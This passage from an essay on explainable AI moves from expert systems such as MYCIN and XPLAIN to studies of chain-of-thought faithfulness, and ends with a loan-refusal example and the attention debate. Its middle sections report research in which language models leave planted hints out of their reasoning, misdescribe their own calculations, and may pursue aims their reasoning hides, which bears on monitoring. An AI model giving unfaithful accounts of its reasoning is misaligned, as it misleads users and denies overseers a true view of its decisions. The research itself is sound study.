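Wallis and Shortliffe gave another example of missing support, a rule that recommended combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from another family but didn't mention that the two work better together against a particular serious infection. They said MYCIN's designers had written the rules for efficiency, so the rules often left out causes that experts knew but a novice might need. They also pointed out that MYCIN gave the same explanations whatever the questioner's aims or background. Clancey tried to remedy this in GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach students. It added rules about teaching and distinguished four levels of knowledge, from beginner to expert.

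Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a program that translates its code or its trace into English can describe what it did, but can't show why that was reasonable. Programmers need the justification only while writing the program, so it never appears in the code.

William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) described a system that wrote a program and recorded the reasons behind its code. He tested it on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. XPLAIN started with medical facts, such as that digitalis and high blood calcium can both disturb the heart's rhythm. It also used general principles, such as reducing a drug's dose if something else about the patient makes its dangerous effects more likely. From these it generated code that checked the patient's calcium and adjusted the dose. If a doctor asked why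 the program needed the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could trace its record back to the risk to the heart.

XPLAIN's explanations were justifications, but they also described where the decision came from, because the code was derived from the medical facts they cited. In this respect XPLAIN was better than the reasoning engine that Doran and colleagues later proposed, whose knowledge base had no connection to the model. But XPLAIN's method works only if a computer can derive the whole program from knowledge that people have written down, and neural networks aren't made that way.

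Wick and Thompson partly separated a system's explanations from its reasoning in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992). They thought that human experts often explain a conclusion by constructing a new, more direct argument for it instead of retracing their steps. Their system therefore used a separate store of knowledge for explanations. In their example, an expert system diagnosed why a concrete dam was under too much pressure, and the explainer turned the evidence and the diagnosis into a story of cause and effect, leaving out much of the search that had produced the diagnosis. Such a story may be easier to follow than a trace of the search, but an engineer looking for a mistake in the expert system might not find it there.

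These researchers mostly argued from examples of rules and programs. Their work is good evidence that traces omit useful knowledge, but weaker evidence of how much the omissions matter, because they didn't measure how much better people worked with one kind of explanation than another. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw the justification of a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993, he preferred to call justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but don't prove that the rule is correct.

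### Four criteria for a chain of thought

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer that follows it, but so can calculations inside the network that never appear in the text. The model also has no list of rules that it could print to explain the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Barez and colleagues want a chain of thought to meet four criteria before anyone calls it faithful, even if it looks like a full explanation, as this one does. Some of the failures in this table are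 invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the triangle example could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Someone changes a step to its opposite, and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | The question contains a wrong total of 32, and the model copies it without mentioning it |
| Completeness | The chain includes every critical cause of the answer | The model recognises a triangle from its training data but mentions only the theorem |
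| Soundness | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | The chain gives the third side as 16 and then adds 13 |

To count as complete for Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought only has to include the causes that matter. They accept that it can't report every calculation in the network, and cite Fleisher's argument that simplified models can still provide understanding.

They are less clear about soundness. They say it isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because the model itself may reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. The first position is more convincing. If a model multiplies when it should add and its chain of thought shows the multiplication, the chain is unsound but gives a faithful account of the mistake.

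Barez and colleagues collect evidence that models break these criteria. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. In its chain of thought, the model appeared to calculate an intermediate value of 0.8 and then reach 4. When the researchers traced the activity inside the network, they found that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it led to 4. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in one step and later used the correct value without mentioning the correction, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

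Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with something like a memorised table. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This shows that a model's later description of its own working can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it.

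Part of the problem may be that these networks carry out many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences that can describe only some of them. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the direct evidence for this comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B.

### How many researchers rely on chains of thought

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the papers by how much they relied on chains of thought for interpretability. In 21.7 per cent, a central claim depended on the chain being an account of the model's internal computation. For example, researchers might diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning, or argue that a system is safe to release because people can see how it reasons. Another 15.2 per cent presented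 chains of thought as explanations, but their main results did not depend on them.

The share was higher for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, but that sample is too small to mean much. The share did not decline from month to month.

The researchers gave GPT-4o only extracts from each paper, which a program had selected partly by searching for words such as "interpretability" and "transparency". The 21.7 per cent is therefore an estimate, although the researchers checked the classifications in the three high-stakes fields more thoroughly. The figure also measures what papers claim. Some of the chains of thought they rely on could be faithful, but showing this would still require evidence.

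### The hint test

Most of the evidence against chains of thought comes from a simple experiment in which researchers try to influence a model's answer and see whether it mentions the influence. The usual version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the other answers as the hint.
3. Ask the question again with the hint added, for example by writing that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
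4. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
5. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

The result is:

hint-mention rate = switched answers that mention the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The rate is 25 per cent. The other 160 questions don't affect it.

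This test avoids a problem with saliency maps, where nobody knows the correct explanation. Here the researchers know at least one cause of the answer because they planted it. But even if a model mentions the hint, the rest of its reasoning could still be irrelevant, or it could have left out another cause.

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question too. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their chains of thought justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

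Newer models with additional training to reason at length, usually called reasoning models, can do better. Chua and Evans found that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found lower rates, about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

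### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think researchers have read too much into these results. A chain of thought has to compress a huge number of calculations into a few sentences, so it will leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought may omit the hint and be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it. The hint was a professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata that gave an answer, or black squares that marked one. In every combination of model, hint and question set, the chain of thought failed the test for at least 80 per cent of the switched answers, and for nearly all of them when the hint was a tag or black squares.

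They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain must have mattered. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the chains passed this test, and the figure reached 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. The other test retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains they could test this way contained a step that mattered. Gemma did better on the first test and worse on the second, so the two tests' results conflict with each other as well as with those of the hint test.

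Both tests show whether the text or the knowledge it expresses affects the answer, but not whether the text mentions everything important. In Barez and colleagues' terms, a chain of thought can pass them by being causally relevant and still be incomplete. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether faithfulness requires completeness.

The omission may matter more to the person who asked the question than Zaman and Srivastava allow. The hint test keeps only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one, so the hint is normally why the model chose C rather than its original answer. An explanation can leave out thousands of minor calculations without misleading anyone, but leaving out the professor's hint can mislead the user, just as telling the loan applicant about her arrears but not her postcode can mislead her.

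### Asking the model again

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits the hint once might mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. From these, they estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

P(at least one mention in k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For instance, if 2 of 10 switched responses mention the hint and someone picks 3 of the 10 at random, the probability that at least one mentions it is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

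When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability rose to nearly 90 per cent for gemma at 16 attempts. It also rose for the two Llama models but stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was the tags or the black squares, more attempts made hardly any difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that models can report the professor's influence but often leave it out for lack of space, and that the other hints involve a deeper kind of failure.

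The rise from 1 to 16 attempts doesn't show this by itself. If a model mentioned the professor at random in 13 per cent of its chains, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89 per cent. If it mentioned a tag at random in only 0.1 per cent of them, the probability would be under 2 per cent. Different rates of random mention could therefore produce both patterns. Zaman and Srivastava discuss the objection that they are selecting the best responses, but they wrongly treat the steady rise as evidence against random mention. A user also normally sees only one response.

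The researchers' method of detecting mentions was also unreliable. They used another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to decide whether each chain mentioned the hint. Compared with their own labels, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated the tests with three dots and forgotten steps on chains that contained none of the hint's wording, and reached the same conclusions. However, the results from repeated attempts depend directly on counting mentions.

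### Influence through the text

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, because the model reads it in the question, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought. They measured both on chains that didn't mention the hint, using p for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

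indirect effect = p(original question, chain written with hint) − p(original question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 per cent without the hint. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain of thought raises this to 30 per cent, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out of the question but using the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 10 to 50 per cent, the indirect effect is 40 points.

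With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every set of questions. On two of the three sets, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger for gemma. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares.

These results are evidence that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer, since the hint changed the model's reasoning and that reasoning helped change the answer. But the reasoning could still be misleading. Suppose a bank manager tells a loan officer to get an applicant rejected, the officer writes a memo that focuses on her missed payments, and a committee rejects her because of the memo. The memo influenced the decision, but the applicant could read all of it without learning about the manager.

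Zaman and Srivastava also ran some of their tests on larger models. When the hint was black squares, up to 72 per cent of the chains from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B that failed the hint test passed the test with three dots. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, repeated attempts produced more mentions of every kind of hint. When the hint was metadata tags, its chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely.

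Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Both sides agree that researchers should combine several tests. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, but their results show that a chain's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the whole chain is unfaithful.

### Results on newer reasoning models

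Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged the hint's influence. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had little to do with model size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

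How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that the model had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. The influence of a user's casual suggestion may therefore be harder to detect in a chain of thought than that of an obvious attempt to cheat.

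These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the judging. Young also tried a method that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young didn't check either method against human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

In a separate comparison, Young searched for words related to the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer, which is the part a user would normally read. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a final answer is often much shorter than the reasoning, and a word such as "professor" may appear in the reasoning only because the model is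 restating the question. Still, someone who sees only the answer would rarely learn of the hint, even if the chain of thought mentions it.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. The 11 models tested in December 2025 mentioned hints in only 20.7 per cent of responses. The rate was 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mehta counted every response to a question with a hint, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so its explanation didn't need to mention it.

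The differences are clearest for DeepSeek-R1, which all four of these groups tested.

| Researchers | Responses they counted | Share that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All responses to questions with hints | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Switched answers | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Switched answers | 59% |
| Young | Switched answers, with more explicit hints | 74.8% |

Young thinks the gap with Chen and colleagues' results is probably due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and possible updates to the model. A single figure for DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness is therefore informative only with a description of the test.

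Mehta also tried to make the models more open. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 per cent, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models reported hints in 68.2 per cent of responses to questions that had none. Some of these reports may have been miscounted, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response that said "I notice no hints" could count as reporting one.

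When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4 per cent of cases. Mehta sees this as evidence that they had deliberately left the hint out of their reported reasoning. But the original question, which contained the hint, was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint when asked, whether or not the hint had affected its answer.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

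Even if a chain of thought contains the steps that produced the answer, a reader may not be able to pick them out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in mathematical reasoning, mainly by three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They stopped the model before and after a step, let it finish the problem 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

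importance of a step = P(original answer after the step) − P(original answer before the step)

Remarks that look equally important in a model's written reasoning can have different effects on its answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on its chances of reaching the answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised those chances from about 52 to 94 per cent because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

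Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the steps that mattered, defined as those that changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up about 1.8 per cent of the steps in one set of responses from the smallest model. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance but scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Judges trained on the task reached about half of the possible score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 per cent when it was right.

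A necessary step can also score zero. If the model would almost certainly have worked out a subtotal at that point anyway, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer. Du and colleagues accept this. Their measure shows where the outcome changed, not which steps a proof would need. The judges were language models, and people might do better or worse.

Du and colleagues also used their measure in a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint that the author wasn't. The share of responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58 per cent without the hint to 15 per cent with it, because the hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. A model can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the hint, even if nothing in its chain of thought, including that mention, affected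 the answer.

### Is faithfulness too much to ask?

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman remark that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, but we generally don't accept these rationalisations as adequate explanations. Barez and colleagues write that others can often check a person's account against documents, and that researchers may examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. They warn that developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue aims that its chain of thought doesn't reveal.

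An unfaithful chain of thought may still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training data, then justifies it with textbook medical reasoning. A doctor can check that reasoning and decide whether the diagnosis is reasonable, but she can't tell from it that the model might copy the wrong case next time. Developers also report how well chains of thought help people or other systems detect misbehaviour, a property called monitorability. This doesn't require the chain of thought to be a complete explanation.

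Chains of thought are probably most informative on difficult problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, its answer should depend partly on what it wrote. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while responses to easier problems did so less often. But even when a model needs the extra text, the content may not matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler text also improved models' results, apparently because it let them do more computation.

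### How close each generation comes to Doran's definition

MYCIN came close to being what Doran, Schulz and Besold call truly explainable, decades before they wrote their definition. Its rules used ordinary medical concepts, and it printed the same rules that had produced its conclusion. However, Doran and colleagues complained that the rules in a decision tree show how a system reached a decision but not why, and the tetracycline rule has the same fault. XPLAIN came closer because it could supply the missing reason. Neither system offers much help with tasks such as recognising faces, because nobody knows how to write adequate rules for them.

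A chain of thought looks even more like what Doran and colleagues wanted, because it gives a line of reasoning in plain language and can fill in background that MYCIN's rules left out. But no reasoning engine ensures that each step follows from earlier ones or that the answer follows from the steps, so a model can write 16 and then calculate with 13. Users have to work out which steps mattered and what the text left out, so a language model with a chain of thought is still only a comprehensible system in Doran's terms.

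Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, combine the two generations. Their method has a language model translate a question into a computer program, which then calculates the answer. The program's steps actually produce the answer, and anyone who can read the program can check them. But the method works only for questions that a program can express, and it doesn't require the model to show why it translated the question as it did.

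## How does each definition judge the same explanation?

Each definition suggests a way to check whether an explanation is adequate. For the refused loan, the checks might look like this:

- Gunning's is an experiment. People who receive the explanation should do better at a task than people who don't. The applicant has to choose a change that would get her the loan and predict how the bank would treat other people. An auditor who suspects discrimination has to find out whether postcodes affect decisions.
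- Doran's is a search for gaps. The explanation should lead from facts about the applicant to the refusal without leaving any reasoning to the reader.
- For Barredo Arrieta's, someone names an audience and finds out whether the explanation makes the model's functioning clear to those people.
- For faithfulness, someone changes a fact that the explanation mentions, or the model itself, and sees whether the explanation still matches what happens.

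Jacovi and Goldberg describe two common versions of the faithfulness test. To test comprehensiveness, researchers remove the parts that the explanation ranks as most important, and the output should change. To test sufficiency, they keep only those parts, and the output should stay the same.

### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank is choosing between these explanations:

1. The points table with the applicant's sum, 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3, and the pass mark of 5.
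2. A bar chart of the points she lost, with 2 for arrears, 2 for her postcode and none for income or job.
3. The sentence "refused because of arrears".
4. The minimal sufficient reason, which is that her arrears and unlisted postcode guarantee a refusal whatever her income and job.
5. A letter by someone who has never seen the points table. It argues that people who are behind on one debt often fall behind on the next, that a responsible bank shouldn't add to their debts, and that the bank therefore had to refuse her.

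In the table below, "likely" and "unclear" mark verdicts that only an experiment with people could settle. "Disputed" marks verdicts that depend on how someone interprets the definition or the test. Doran's test and the faithfulness test have one column each because their verdicts are the same for both readers.

| Explanation | Gunning: applicant | Gunning: auditor | Doran | Barredo Arrieta: applicant | Barredo Arrieta: auditor | Faithfulness |
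|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table with sum | Likely | Likely | Disputed | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Bar chart | Unclear | Likely | No | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| "Refused because of arrears" | Unclear | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Minimal sufficient reason | Unclear | Likely | Disputed | Unclear | Likely | Yes |
| Letter about lending policy | Unclear | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |

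Gunning and Aha would want an experiment before accepting any of the passes in their columns. Some failures are certain without an experiment, because nobody can learn that the bank also considers postcodes from a sentence that mentions only arrears.

### What the applicant can do with each one

The bar chart is easy to read, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recommend visualisation for people who can't interpret a regression model directly. But the applicant may make a poor choice after reading it. She has lost 4 points and the limit is 2, so fixing either problem would be enough. The chart doesn't show this, so she may think she has to both clear her debt and move house. A labelled line at the 2-point limit would probably help. The minimal sufficient reason could mislead her in the same way.

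"Refused because of arrears" is less accurate than either, but it may be more useful to her. If she believes it, she will clear her arrears, apply again and get the loan. But if asked whether the bank would lend to someone in arrears with a high income, a steady job and a listed postcode, she will wrongly say no. She would do well on DARPA's measure of task performance and badly on its measure of her mental model. An experiment could show how often this happens, but not which measure should count for more.

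The sentence passes the comprehensiveness test for faithfulness, because without arrears she scores 5, but it fails the sufficiency test, because other people in arrears can still reach 5. A researcher who ran only the comprehensiveness test would call both this sentence and "refused because of postcode" faithful.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, would accept a plausible but untrue explanation in some settings. When a service robot does something surprising, for example, it may be better to give the user an explanation she will understand and accept, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour wherever she is likely to see it. The loan applicant will probably see only the bank's decisions about herself, and the sentence about arrears fits those if her income, job and postcode stay the same. But a loan matters more than a robot's route around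 a building, and Sheh and Monteath want the true reason for a decision in legal and safety investigations. They add that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is true or only plausible.

### Is the points table a line of reasoning?

Doran and colleagues would probably call the bare points table interpretable, as they do regression weights, and say that the user must still do the explaining. But a program that also adds up the points and compares the total with the pass mark does the explaining itself, because it shows every step from the applicant's circumstances to the refusal.

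Doran and colleagues could still object that the table shows how the bank decided, not why. If "why" means why a listed postcode deserves 2 points, they are right, but no description of the model could be enough, because the reason is found in the data behind the points or the thinking of the people who chose them. If they only want the reasoning that led to the decision, the table with its sum should be enough.

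The minimal sufficient reason gives a conclusion without its proof, so the reader has to work out that a high income and a steady job together are worth only 3 points. If the solver printed that step, the explanation would pass on this reading too.

### The letter about lending policy

The letter contains a complete argument, so it looks better by Doran's standard than the bar chart. If an automated reasoning system wrote it, the letter might even meet the wording of the definition, though not its purpose of explaining how the model decided.

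The letter could also meet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't require the details or reasons to be true. The applicant may find the letter clear and still get a false idea from it of how the bank decides. The definition is easier to defend if "clear" means that she has understood the model correctly, but they don't say this.

Changing the model is a better test of the letter than changing the applicant's details. The letter gives her arrears as the reason for refusal, and clearing them really would get her the loan, so changing her details may not reveal that the writer never looked at the scoring table. Suppose the bank switched to a table that awarded 5 points for a listed postcode and nothing for anything else. The bank would still refuse her, and the writer would still send the same letter, but the minimal sufficient reason would change to her postcode alone.

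*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning not to confuse faithfulness with a correct argument for the right answer to a task. The letter's argument would be just as good if the bank had never used a model, so the quality of the argument doesn't show that the letter is faithful.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor can see from the points table that postcodes count. The chart and the minimal sufficient reason also show this for our applicant, but the auditor can't rely on the bank to send either. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a loan refusal an adversarial context, because the bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. In a cooperative context, such as when a developer debugs her own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank that is allowed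 to choose among several correct explanations has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to challenge. It could truthfully tell the applicant that clearing her arrears would have got her the loan, and leave out the postcode.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with enough access to test explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions themselves. The auditor can easily do this with the loan model by submitting 16 invented applications, one with a listed postcode and one without for each of the eight combinations of income, job and arrears. In three of the eight pairs, the bank approves only the application with the listed postcode. This shows that postcodes decide some cases, without any explanation from the bank.

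He still has to find out who lives in the listed areas, because neither the points table nor the 16 decisions show whether the list disadvantages a particular ethnic group. A real model may also have dozens or hundreds of features, so he could test only a sample of the combinations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who won't trust the bank's discretion has to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

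### Five kinds of research

This table uses the same tests to classify five common kinds of research under each definition, and lists the evidence a researcher would still have to provide. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as clearing the arrears.

| Research | Gunning | Doran | Barredo Arrieta | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | An interpretable model; show that it helps users | Interpretable; add the reasoning behind the rules | Transparent if people can follow it; test it on them | Exact if the tree makes the decisions; otherwise compare it with the model |
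| Saliency maps | A way to explain deep learning; show that users rely on the model more appropriately | Comprehensible; state how the highlighted parts led to the output | A feature relevance method; show that the audience understands the map | A claim about what mattered; hide those parts or change the model |
| Counterfactuals | A partial rationale; show that users can predict other cases | A comparison; add the steps that lead to the decision | A local explanation; show that the audience can use it | A claim about one changed case; run that case |
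| Studies of a network's internal mechanisms | Raw material for an explanation; present it to end users | Interpretable or comprehensible; reason from the parts to the output | A way to clarify the model; name who can understand it | A claim about causes; alter the mechanism and check the output |
| Chain of thought | A rationale in words; show that users make better decisions | Comprehensible; check that the steps lead to the answer | A text explanation; show that it makes the model clear | A claim about the model's reasoning; edit the steps or plant a hint |

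All five explanations fit Gunning's and Barredo Arrieta's definitions fairly easily, though confirming this takes studies with people. None is truly explainable by Doran's definition without further work, although Doran and colleagues want research on interpretable and comprehensible systems to continue. Faithfulness depends on whether an explanation's claims about the model are correct, regardless of who can understand them.

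### Where the classifications conflict

Sheh and Monteath rank decision trees much higher than Doran and colleagues do. They ask whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision, whether it covers how training produced the model, and whether it teaches people about other cases. A decision tree can meet all three criteria if its developers keep records from training. The disagreement is also partly about size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can work through all of it, and decomposable if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation. A tree with thousands of branches may be decomposable but not simulatable.

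Sheh and Monteath also think differing definitions cause much of the argument over whether neural networks are explainable. Some researchers only ask which inputs the network used, and a saliency map can offer an answer. Others want to know *how* it used them, which the map doesn't show.

A saliency map can pass one test of an explanation and fail another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal validity, which is whether the highlighted region influences the prediction, from causability, which is whether the explanation gives a pathologist a useful medical understanding. A map that highlights the edge of a microscope slide has low causability, but it has causal validity if the model relies on the edge.

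Innani and colleagues also call a network interpretable if a pathologist can inspect its output, such as an outline of every cell nucleus, even when the network's inner workings are too complex to follow. Doran and colleagues require the user to understand how inputs become outputs, so they wouldn't call that network interpretable.

The value of counterfactuals is disputed as well. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) say that a list of important features may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations, including counterfactuals, pointless or even harmful when the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. Both positions can be right, because a doctor and the company that built her software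 usually want the same outcome.

However, a counterfactual that is true of a model may not be true of a patient. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. "Your risk would be lower if you had asthma" could therefore faithfully explain the model's prediction, but it would be bad medical advice.

Studies of internal mechanisms fit Gunning's definition least well. DARPA's intended user depends on a system's decisions and has a task to do, while the readers of these studies are mostly other researchers. Gunning and Aha write that summarising a system's inner workings isn't a sufficient explanation. A paper could therefore correctly identify how a language model adds two numbers, prove it by altering the mechanism, and still have only the first half of what DARPA wanted. Sheh and Monteath similarly give the extreme case of a printout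 of every weight and activation in a network, which comes straight from the decision process but which nobody could use.

The tests may agree more often on explanations in words than these examples suggest. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models' more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, and that larger models generally wrote better ones. But the sample was small, and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged plausibility. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether a particular explanation was faithful.

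### The dispute over attention

Research on attention is a clear example of work that succeeds by one definition of explainability and fails by another. Many language-processing models use attention, which gives each word in a text a weight and uses the weights to combine information about the words. Researchers often presented these weights as explanations. If a model classified a film review as positive and gave "brilliant" a high weight, the word seemed to explain the classification.

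Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a variety of language tasks. The attention weights often didn't match other measures of which words mattered, such as how much leaving a word out changed the output. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that a model's weights don't provide a meaningful explanation if it can reach the same verdict while attending to "brilliant" or to "by".

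In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the replacement test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not the only one, so an alternative doesn't make it false.

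They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, a model forced to give every word the same weight scored 0.960 out of 1, and one with normal attention scored 0.964. Replacing the attention weights in a model for this task therefore proves little, because they hardly affect its performance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete rival models to make the same predictions as the originals but with different attention weights. On film reviews, a rival scored 0.905 and the original 0.902, although their weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.693. This supports Jain and Wallace's main concern, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say it should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

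Their last test favoured attention. They gave each set of attention weights to a simpler model that looked at each word without its neighbours. On the film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival model's weights. The original weights also beat the rival's on two of the other three sets of texts, and the two scored almost the same on the third.

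This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a different model made the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that what the weights capture does not depend on the model, but a faithful explanation has to describe the model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether explanations need to be plausible, faithful or both. If plausibility is enough, rival weights don't count against attention, but researchers then have to ask people what they think of the explanations, which Jain and Wallace hadn't done. If an explanation must show how inputs lead to predictions, they accept that rival weights are a serious problem.

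Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, used a test closer to Gunning's. They considered only tasks in which attention weights matched other measures of importance, and studied whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the models and reliance on them. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even for these tasks. However, DARPA's goal was appropriate trust rather than simply more trust.

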